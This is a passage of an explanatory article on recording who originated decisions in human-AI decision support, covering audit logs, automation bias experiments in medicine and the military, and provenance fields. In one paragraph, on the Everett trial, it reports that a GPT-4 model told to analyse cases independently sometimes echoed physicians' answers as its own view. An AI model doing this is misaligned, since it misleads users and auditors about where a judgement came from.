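# Recording who originated each decision in human and AI decision support teams

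## What does it mean to say who originated a decision?

A decision support system is software that proposes, ranks or filters options and leaves the formal decision to a person. Hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses and drug doses, armed forces to nominate targets, and employers to sort job applicants. A proposal is any option the system offers, whether the screen labels it a recommendation, an alert, a nomination or a draft. The operator is the person who accepts, changes or rejects the proposal.

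These systems usually keep an audit log, a time-stamped list of events. The log normally includes the name of the person who approved a choice, but it may not show where the choice came from. A provenance record would show this, because it is made at the time and lists who or what proposed, changed and approved each option, and in what order.

A single order on a hospital ward is enough to show the difference. Suppose the log holds the line "ceftriaxone 2 g daily, approved by Dr Lind, 14:07". Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic, and the patient has pneumonia. Any of these four histories could lie behind the line:

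- Lind chose ceftriaxone 2 g before opening the system, which then proposed the same thing.
- The system proposed ceftriaxone 2 g before Lind had formed a view, and she accepted it.
- Lind had settled on a different antibiotic, saw the proposal and switched.
- The system proposed ceftriaxone 1 g, and Lind doubled the dose.

The log line, including the time, is identical in all four cases, but they call for different responses if the order turns out to be wrong. If Lind switched away from a better drug, the hospital has reason to examine the system and how its doctors use it. The system's only possible fault is that it did not flag her choice if she chose the drug unaided.

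### Origin, authority and effect

People who ask "who made this decision?" may mean its originator, its approver, or anyone whose contribution changed the outcome. The originator is the person or system that first proposed the option that was finally chosen. The approver is the person whose consent gives the choice its authority, whoever originated it. Causal contribution is harder to determine because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, such as what Lind would have ordered if the system had been switched off.

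| What happened | Originator | Approver | Did the proposal change the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind chose first and the system agreed | Lind | Lind | No, unless she would otherwise have had second thoughts |
| The system proposed and Lind accepted | The system | Lind | Unknown; she might have chosen the same drug unaided |
| Lind held another view and switched | The system | Lind | Very probably, unless other news arrived in between, such as a lab result |
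| Lind edited the proposal | The system for the drug, Lind for the dose | Lind | Unknown for the drug; the dose is hers, though the proposal may have influenced it |

The ordinary log fills in only the approver column, which never varies.

Who originated a decision is a separate question from what influenced it. A system may originate an order that the doctor would have written anyway, so that it only saves her some typing. It may also influence an order it did not originate. If the system proposes 4 g, and Lind, who had 1 g in mind, rejects the proposal and writes 2 g, she is the originator of the 2 g dose. Her choice is an override, meaning a final choice that departs from the proposal. But seeing the 4 g figure may well have led her to choose a higher dose. Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of a first-seen value or answer on a later judgement.

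Edited proposals are the hardest to record when there is only one field for the originator. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of people editing images with AI, found that participants could credit some decisions within a single edited region to themselves and others to the AI. Repeated revision could mean either that the person was still directing the work or that they eventually gave up. Reviewing the history sometimes reminded participants of choices they had forgotten, but it did not always change their view of who had contributed what.

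Influence can also enter before there is any option to edit. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) examines attribution in the goals and requirements behind a finished product rather than in the product itself, and separates direct shaping of a goal from indirect influence on it. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper, research at this level suggests that AI has limited influence on a work's broad direction and more on lower-level requirements and small decisions, which users do not always notice. The same paper warns that traces of this influence can be evidence about accountability but cannot settle who is responsible when an AI-shaped judgement does harm. Responsibility also depends partly on legal tests.

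The number of people involved also matters. Researchers use the phrase "human-AI team" loosely. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on the subject in full and found that 14 of the 27 dealing with one person and one AI used the vocabulary of teams or collaboration. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output. In a team of one operator and one system, the operator normally approves the decision too, but in a larger team someone else may approve it. For example, a junior doctor may accept the AI's proposal and present it on the ward round as her own plan. The consultant who signs it has never seen the screen, so the approval is real but doesn't show that the plan came from the AI.

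### Why the first answer matters

To tell these histories apart, we need to know what the operator thought before seeing the system's proposal. The operator's answer recorded at that stage is called the initial judgement. Without it, two quite different measures of reliance are easy to confuse.

The acceptance rate is the share of proposals that the operator's final choice matches. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the operator changes to the proposal, counting only those where their initial judgement differed from it. Suppose two doctors each see 100 proposals. The first had already reached the same answer in 95 cases and kept her own answer in the other five. The second had already reached the same answer in 80 cases and changed to the proposal in 15 of the other 20. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%, but the first doctor's switch rate is zero and the second's is 75%.

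A log that stores proposals beside final choices is enough to calculate the acceptance rate, but not the switch rate. A high switch rate is not in itself a fault, since a doctor who defers to a more accurate system may be helping patients. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Detecting it requires both an initial judgement and some knowledge of the right answer, and many experiments on the subject use both.

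### Shaping a decision without proposing one

A system can steer a choice without proposing anything. It can rank a list, so the operator reads the top entries carefully and the bottom ones late or never. It can filter the options, so the operator chooses freely but only among those that are left. It can also leave a case out. For example, if a monitoring program raises no alert for a patient who is getting worse, a doctor who might have made a decision never gets the occasion to make one.

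*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists four stages at which automation can enter: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Critics proposed these stages to refine a ten-level scale from 1978 that runs from full human control to full computer control. Shneiderman objects that the scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. The stages are useful here because a system can gather and analyse all the information and leave the choice to a person, and a log that begins at the choice will then show only the person.

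Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied hiring at a municipality that was considering a commercial recruitment tool. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and returns a ranked list. In the existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored the CVs on a four-grade scale and then met to agree a shortlist. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks followed, and the hiring manager made the final choice. The researchers used more than ten hours of interviews with staff and the vendor to map this process and model three ways of fitting the tool into it.

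In the lightest arrangement, the tool collects applications and checks them against the mandatory requirements, and people assess everyone who passes. A deeper integration replaces the two human scores with the tool's ranking but keeps the shortlisting meeting. Brännström and colleagues expect this to bias the meeting towards the tool's ranking. Participants would arrive without opinions of their own, and they could accept the ranking without effort but would have to read each candidate's detailed scores to depart from it. The deepest integration removes the meeting. Applicants ranked above a threshold go on to tests and interviews, and those below it are rejected, "unseen by any human assessor".

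The hiring manager in that last arrangement still makes a real choice, and a log naming her as the approver of the appointment would be accurate, but she chooses only among people the system selected. The system rejected the other applicants by applying a threshold that somebody had approved, and nobody approved those rejections individually. A provenance record that begins when the manager receives the shortlist therefore starts too late to show where the appointment came from, and it omits most of the people the process affected.

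The software is the same in all three arrangements, so examining the product alone cannot show its influence. All three are also models, because the municipality had not yet installed the tool and nobody watched recruiters use it. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that did the paid assessment. These limitations hardly matter for the threshold, since nobody can judge an applicant without receiving any information about them. But the claim about the meeting is a prediction about behaviour, which only observation could confirm.

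The study also found the opposite mistake, in which a recruiter would have taken a person's judgement for a machine's. The vendor sent a minority of applicants to human evaluators, whose scores looked exactly like the automated ones. The two kinds of score were not interchangeable, because human scorers considered an applicant's earlier answers when marking later ones, whereas the software marked each answer separately. Long before AI was introduced, the shortlisting meetings had left few records beyond personal notes and rough scores. After the assessment, the municipality began logging its informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which applicants a human had scored.

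### From data provenance to decision provenance

Recording where a decision came from grew out of recording where data came from. Data provenance is information about a piece of data's source, its movements, the steps that processed it and the things it depended on. Scientists use it so that others can reproduce their results. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a common model for provenance records called PROV.

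Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, extended the practice to automated decisions. They were concerned about chains of systems that belong to different organisations. In one of their examples, a predictive model takes in sensor data and its inferences go into a datastore. Another process queries the datastore and passes the result, along with a further input, to a second model that triggers an action. A faulty sensor at the start of a chain like this could cause trouble far away, with no visible connection between the two. They define decision provenance as the use of provenance methods to expose the whole "decision pipeline", which covers the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its effects, both when people design the systems and when the systems run. They distinguish it from DECProv, an earlier vocabulary for modelling the specifics of a decision-making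 process.

Under their concept, a record might show which legal entity supplied the data and which received it, how each system was configured and processed the data, and what staff did. Investigators could use the record to trace a failure to its source, and companies could use it to show that they had met their obligations.

It is much less useful for establishing what the operator was thinking. Singh and colleagues describe two ways of capturing provenance. An application can report the events its designers chose to record, or the underlying platform, such as an operating system, can observe data as it moves between programs. They concede that employees' "intentions or thoughts" are rather unobservable by technical means, and that capturing them requires manual input. On Lind's ward, a pipeline record would show a proposal leaving the system at 14:05 and an order arriving at 14:07. It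 would distinguish the case in which she doubled the dose, but the other three cases would look alike.

Later definitions became broader. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) adapted the web consortium's wording, so that a decision's provenance describes the people, institutions, entities and activities that produced, influenced or delivered it. "Influenced" is broad enough that it would cover a ranking or a filter. Still, current usage tends to focus on the machine. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, uses "decision provenance" for the record of why an automated workflow took one branch and not another, and cites PROV-AGENT, an extension of PROV that stores an AI agent's prompts, responses and decisions.

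So the 2018 gap remains. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) observes that these tools organise their records around model calls or agent actions and omit the user's own state and assessment. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) also finds that provenance models describe where an object came from and what happened to it, which a decision record can cite as evidence, but do not record how someone resolved a particular case.

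### Consent and veto

Approval takes two basic forms, which aviation researchers call management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, as Billings (1991) describes it in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the automation pursues goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before it starts a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for instance, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation carries out everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this arrangement in plans for air traffic control that would have given aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and left the controller to manage the exceptions.

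Military vocabulary has a similar pair of terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes "human in the loop" weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected, and "human on the loop" weapons, whose engagements an operator can monitor and halt. The in-the-loop definition establishes who had authority over the decision but not who or what originated it, because it does not distinguish an officer who found the target from one who accepted a machine's nomination.

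Consent always produces an event, so the log can record who pressed the button and when. An unused veto produces none, so an operator who studied a pending action and was content with it looks the same in the log as one who was out of the room. Under the veto arrangement, pending actions also benefit from the default effect, people's tendency to keep an option that takes effect unless someone acts to change it.

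Billings thought consent was the better way to keep pilots involved, provided it was informed, and he added that human factors researchers still had to find out how to stop it from becoming perfunctory. An approval is a rubber stamp if the person giving it did not examine the proposal in a way that could have led to a different choice, and we can't tell from a button press whether they did. Even people acting in good faith can miss problems in what they approve. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied 30 Boeing 757 pilots and found that they often failed to spot conflicts in what the automation proposed, especially under time pressure, and so let the actions go ahead.

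## How often does a machine's proposal become the operator's choice?

Researchers measure how often people give up their own answer because a machine offered a different one. Across studies, the rate ranges from one trial in seven to two in three. Some of this variation reflects real differences between people and tasks, but much of it comes from differences in which trials the researchers counted.

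### Anchoring, defaults and automation bias

Anchoring depends on whether the operator sees the machine's proposal before forming her own judgement. Suppose Lind opens the chart and the screen already shows a dose of 4 g. On the usual explanation, she starts from that figure, considers how ill the patient is, and adjusts downwards until the dose seems reasonable. People tend to stop adjusting too soon, so she ends up with a higher dose than if she had started from 1 g. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the system, and she may sincerely believe she ignored it. If she writes down her own dose before seeing the screen, the proposal can't affect that first figure.

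A default is the option that applies unless someone changes it. Here the ordering screen opens with "2 g daily" filled in, and one click sends the order. To prescribe anything else, Lind has to clear the field, type a new figure and perhaps pick a reason from a menu. On a busy shift she may leave the dose as it is without comparing it with any alternative. This effect doesn't depend on whether she trusts the software, since a pharmacist could have typed in the figure years ago. A hospital can measure the effect by changing the pre-filled dose or leaving the field blank, while keeping the rest of the screen the same.

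Defaults can also be organisational habits. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to a series of human and machine failures. An automated decision aid made the first error, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped that error go uncorrected.

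Automation bias depends on the source of the proposal. Lind accepts the dose because a system produced it, and she uses its output instead of reading the chart herself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces this account to studies of airline pilots in the 1990s, which distinguished two kinds of error. Operators make an error of commission when they follow a wrong proposal despite other available evidence against it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them, even though other evidence called for action.

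The best-known example of an error of commission comes from a flight simulator. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire, and 75% of the pilots shut down the healthy engine. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake. A pilot makes an error of omission by letting the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter clearly shows the discrepancy.

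Some researchers think automation bias comes from saving mental effort, and others think it comes from trusting the machine too much. Jovchevski and colleagues use this disagreement to separate a weak form of the bias, in which the operator never looks at the contradictory evidence, from a strong form, in which she sees it and follows the system anyway. Both forms require that she be able to check the evidence, so if her employer gives her so many cases that she can't check any of them, they would not call her errors automation bias.

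Experiments can at least partly separate the three mechanisms by controlling when people see the proposal and what they must do to depart from it.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants a simulated drone mission with twelve destinations. At each one, participants saw eight grey aerial images, one at a time for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant decided which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its own identification, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

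To encourage participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot's script described it as fallible and left the final decision to the participant. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was right.

The robot's identifications were unrelated to the images. It contradicted the participant in half the trials, regardless of who was correct. The first experiment tested 135 undergraduates in a laboratory, and the second tested 423 Americans online.

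| | Students in the laboratory | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot contradicted it | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when contradicted | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct after a contradiction | 53.8% | 41.3% |

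The first row is a true switch rate. Participants committed to an initial answer before the robot gave its answer, so the robot could not have anchored that initial answer.

The design explains why accuracy fell by 18 points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct student. The students' initial answers were 72% correct, so the robot was right in only about 28% of the disagreements. A student who always switched to the robot's answer would have finished near 28%.

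It is harder to say whether the participants were foolish to switch. They were unsure of themselves, with initial confidence averaging about 55 out of 100, and they got no feedback that would show how good the robot was. Holbrook and colleagues reply that a robot that disagreed half the time, after admitting that it makes mistakes, might have aroused some suspicion. Instead, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task above their own, 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. Those who thought it more capable switched more often.

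The machine's appearance hardly mattered. A physically present humanoid had no more influence than a projected one, and online participants switched 65% of the time for a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box. Participants' initial decisions mattered more. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they were somewhat more resistant to advice that pointed towards killing.

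A record of final answers would not show how confident people were in them. In the laboratory, the people who switched rated their confidence no higher afterwards (48 out of 100) than before (49). When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and they did not recruit soldiers, police officers or emergency medical staff. The experiment shows that ordinary people who are unsure of what they saw will defer to a machine they know almost nothing about. An officer with hours to examine a target, other intelligence to consult and long experience with the software might behave quite differently.

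### West Point cadets and the public

A second line of research uses aircraft identification. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each respondent looked at ten pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds, and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden.

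After most answers, the respondent received an identification from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether its answer was correct. The respondent could then keep or change the first answer. In the remaining trials, the respondent received no advice and the first answer was final.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. Harder pictures raised the rate by only three or four percentage points. After AI advice, the predicted rate was highest among respondents moderately familiar with AI, at 29%, compared with 19% among the least familiar and 22% among the most familiar.

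In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper's several sets of percentages can look inconsistent because they have different denominators.

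| Measure | Trials counted | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the first answer | All trials with advice, from AI or a human | 23% | 14% |
| Changed the first answer | Not stated | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | Easier trials, as a share of 1,592 (public) and 516 (cadets) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | Easier trials with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
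| Did not follow correct AI advice | Easier trials, as a share of the same 1,592 and 516 | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows contain two pairs of figures that don't match. The higher pair comes from the paper's descriptive tables, which leave out the trials without advice. The lower pair comes from the running text, which gives no denominator. Including the trials without advice would only reduce 23% to about 20% and 14% to about 12%, so their omission can't explain the difference. In both pairs, the cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public.

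Even the higher pair of rates understates how often people switched when the advice contradicted them, because it includes trials in which the advice confirmed their first answer. There were two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so roughly half the advice would have contradicted the respondent. If hardly anyone dropped an answer that the advice confirmed, as in Holbrook's experiments, the switch rates in disagreements would be closer to 46% for the public and 28% for the cadets. This rough estimate brings the public much closer to Holbrook's participants.

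Kahn and colleagues gave wrong advice only on the easier pictures, where a careful respondent could check the answer against a guide. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 143 trials and cadets in 20. These counts are 9.0% and 3.9% of totals that also include trials with correct advice, where this error was impossible. Counting only trials with wrong advice roughly doubles both rates, and the cadets' rate remains less than half the public's.

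Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. AI tools became far more common in the three years between the two surveys. The researchers argue that this matters little because both surveys used the same pictures and most people still know little about AI. They also accept that greater exposure by 2025 explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI knowledge and experience. The cadets also all attended one American academy, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public group.

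The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, little better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But no one tested the cadets before and after their training, and the 236 who took part were volunteers from a class of 529.

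One result does suggest that cadets considered how well the adviser had been tested. On the paper's lower scale, they changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates barely differed between the two descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In this experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, but in service an officer would want to know whether a system had passed its tests.

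### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Neither military experiment used people who did the task for a living, but experiments on mammography have. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

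| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are very large, but they don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did compared with having no AI. The readers had a suggestion in every case, so the left-hand column includes any help they got from correct ones. They also didn't record an initial judgement, so some of them may have made the same mistake on their own. The comparison across experience levels is more reliable. When the system suggested too high a category, the least experienced readers followed it significantly more than either of the other groups.

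*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the readers were responding to a simulated product, so the figures can't be applied directly to a deployed one. The error rate is also a problem, because a radiologist whose software was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would presumably soon notice. The experiment might therefore overestimate automation bias, but it could also underestimate it, since users may be least prepared for errors from a tool that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

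Experience gave fuller protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers assess 20 cases with and without AI. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Each level had so few readers that one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change the result.

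Those experiments mostly concern errors of commission. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when the machine misses something. They recruited ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI product, which marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

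In 14 cases the patient had cancer and the AI failed to detect it. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers working alone and 39% with the AI available. Since the readers had already shown they could find many of these cancers, the absence of a prompt seems to have led them to miss some they could have diagnosed. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on those images with the AI (0.44 against 0.47), which is consistent with a less thorough search, although this change is small compared with the drop in detection.

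The AI's false alarms did not have a similar effect. In another 14 cases, the AI marked a healthy breast, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software scored its marks 35 and 10 out of 100. The number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

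In this pilot study, every reader worked first without the AI and then with it, so the passage of time could account for part of the change. The researchers also chose cases so that the AI was wrong in 28 of 60, far more often than readers would expect in ordinary screening. Unlike Dratsch's experiment, though, the study by Taib and colleagues recorded each reader's unaided answers on the same images they later read with the AI.

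### Judging before or after the AI

In most of the mammography experiments, readers who used the AI could see its suggestion before settling on an answer, so anchoring and automation bias may both have affected them. To study the effect of order, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised it in *From Tool to Teammate*, in which 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4.

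In one group, physicians could use the AI from the start. In the other, they first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and revised or kept what they had written. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

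The group that saw the AI first averaged 85% and the group that judged first averaged 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly better, by 8.9%. The initial answers from the group that judged first, written without AI, averaged 75%.

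Order may still affect how much the AI influences physicians. The AI alone scored 87%, above the physicians' unaided average, so the more they took from it, the better they were likely to do. We would expect the AI-first group's advantage on final diagnoses if people anchored on a good proposal. But the trial measured the quality of answers, and the researchers planted no wrong proposals, so we can't tell from it which order protects better against a bad one.

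Cases took an average of 688 seconds in the judge-first group and 631 in the other group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Six physicians in the judge-first group had not always followed the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their answers. Without those six, the difference grew to 92 seconds per case and became statistically significant.

The trial also found signs that physicians' answers influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts suggested that it did not always do so, and the researchers then checked how much its answers overlapped with the physicians' own. If the AI repeats a doctor's idea as its own independent opinion, a record that names the AI as the originator is wrong. The doctor may also become more confident because the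 AI appears to have reached the same answer independently. Withholding her answer until the model has produced its own would avoid this.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face appeared with guidance that supposedly came from humans or from AI. The guidance was correct half the time, making it as unreliable as the advice from Holbrook's robot. Among people who received AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those who received human guidance, the study found no such link with trust in humans. Because participants gave no answer before seeing the guidance, the results can't show which individual answers it changed.

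Recording an initial judgement also lets researchers ask people why they changed it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their assessments. Their reasons for changing a rating were divided fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and another or no clear reason. When only their confidence changed, they usually cited trust in the AI.

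A resident who looks again after seeing the machine's proposal and finds a lesion she had missed has used the proposal as its designers intended. Another may make the same change only because she assumes the machine knows better. Both cases count as switches and end in the same rating.

One experiment tried to measure anchoring and automation bias separately. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI suggestions, and then with suggestions plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the software. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. According to a summary on the research website Human-AI Coevolution, the rates in the altered cases were 36.1% for automation bias and 33.9% for anchoring without heatmaps, and both fell to about 17% with them. Because the heatmaps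 came last, practice may explain some of the improvement, and six readers are too few to establish how much the two biases differ.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject correct advice from machines. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when someone prefers their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets', and conclude that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

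The denominator makes that conclusion doubtful. The totals of 1,592 and 516 are very close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice, so they may include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If they do, a cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, received matching advice and kept her answer would count as having failed to follow correct advice. The 45% would then consist mostly of cases in which the cadet and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that even when the AI disagreed, cadets may have kept their answers because they were confident in them, rather than because they particularly distrusted the machine.

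Better evidence comes from routine screening in Stockholm, where trained staff were making decisions about real patients. According to DOTmed, a medical trade outlet, Capio St Göran Hospital used AI as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for 54,991 women.

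| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer found among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |

The radiologists gave a colleague's suspicion far more weight than the AI's. They recalled women more often when two radiologists agreed than when one radiologist and the AI agreed, although cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled in the second group.

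Most of the flags raised only by the AI may have been false alarms, and the radiologists may have been good at picking out the serious ones. For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, they recalled about 46 women and found about 10 cancers. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, they recalled 142 women and found about five cancers. Only follow-up, which the investigators planned, would show how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that trained staff simply approve whatever the machine proposes. The Stockholm radiologists were reluctant to act on the AI's flags, whereas Taib's readers, who did related work, relied too much on the AI when it flagged nothing.

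For their military case, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with a wrong judgement. None of the experiments above reproduces that stress. The cadets had seconds to identify an aircraft, but they were in no danger and knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

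The crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct proposal only if the system proposed "civilian airliner" and they overruled it. The US Navy's investigation described something closer to the crew misreading or misreporting the system's readings, in which case there was no proposal to reject. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

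## What must a record contain to show where a choice came from?

Investigators could tell that the crew of the USS Vincennes had misreported the aircraft's climb because the ship's system had stored its own data. An ordinary hospital log holds too little data for that kind of comparison. To show where an order came from, the record has to start before the proposal appears and continue until someone approves the final choice.

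The table fills in nine fields for the case in which Dr Lind had settled on one antibiotic, saw the system's proposal and switched. The details are invented.

| Field | Lind's case | What nobody can recover if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The case as it stood | The chart at 14:02, with no allergies listed | What she and the system could have known |
| Initial judgement | Amoxicillin 1 g three times daily, saved at 14:04 | Whether she switched or already agreed |
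| Proposal and model version | Ceftriaxone 2 g daily, from version 3.2 | What the system offered, and which software to test |
| Display | First of three options, on screen at 14:05, dose already filled in | Whether she saw it, and whether she saw it before judging |
| What she opened | The allergy history, but not the X-ray report | Which evidence she had in front of her |
| Response | Accepted at 14:06 | Whether she took up the proposal or reached the same order another way |
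| Edit | None | Which parts of the order are hers |
| Stated reason | "Better cover for a severe case" | How she explained the choice at the time |
| Final approval | Lind, 14:07 | Whose authority the order carried |

### What each field proves

A chart changes throughout the day. A reviewer who opens it a week later will see a lab result from 15:00 beside an order from 14:07, and may blame Lind for ignoring the result. Saving a copy of the chart as Lind saw it, or a reference to that exact version, prevents this mistake. The record should also preserve the system's inputs in one of these ways, since the system may have used an older copy of the chart than the one Lind read.

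The initial judgement is good evidence only if Lind saved it before the proposal appeared, so the time the proposal reached her screen, not the time the system produced it, is as important as the entry itself. Clocks on two computers can easily differ by a minute, so the events also need a shared clock or a single numbered sequence. Asking for a first answer may affect the final one, which is why Everett's trial compared the two orders.

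A hospital that reruns a case next month may get a different answer from a newer version of the software, so the log has to keep the proposal as well as the version number. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* sets a minimum record for cases where a model's output decides which step comes next: the model version, the state of its input, the rule or threshold applied, and the branch taken. Those items would also cover a ranking, a filter or an alert that never fired. Without the threshold, a reviewer can't tell whether the system missed a deteriorating patient or detected the change and suppressed the alert.

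A record of what the operator opened can help expose a rubber-stamped approval, but it can't prove that an approval was careful. If Lind never opened the X-ray report, she almost certainly didn't read it on that system, though a colleague may have told her the result. If she did open it, she may have read every line or only glanced at it.

When one doctor responds to a proposal, edits it and approves the plan, the three steps look like one event. They need separate entries when a junior doctor accepts the proposal and a consultant signs the plan. Many systems lose edits because they overwrite the old dose and keep only the final one.

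A stated reason proves only what the operator was willing to write at the time. She may not know why the proposal persuaded her, and if she must give a reason for every order, she may click the first one on the menu. The stated reason is still worth keeping, because an explanation she gives after the patient has been harmed will be influenced by the outcome.

### One decision written in PROV

The record must also link its fields so that a reader can tell which proposal led to which order. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance model, is a standard way to write those links. It describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is something with fixed content, such as a version of a chart or a proposal. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility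 for an activity.

Here is Lind's switch in a simplified form of PROV's notation, with comments after the double slashes:
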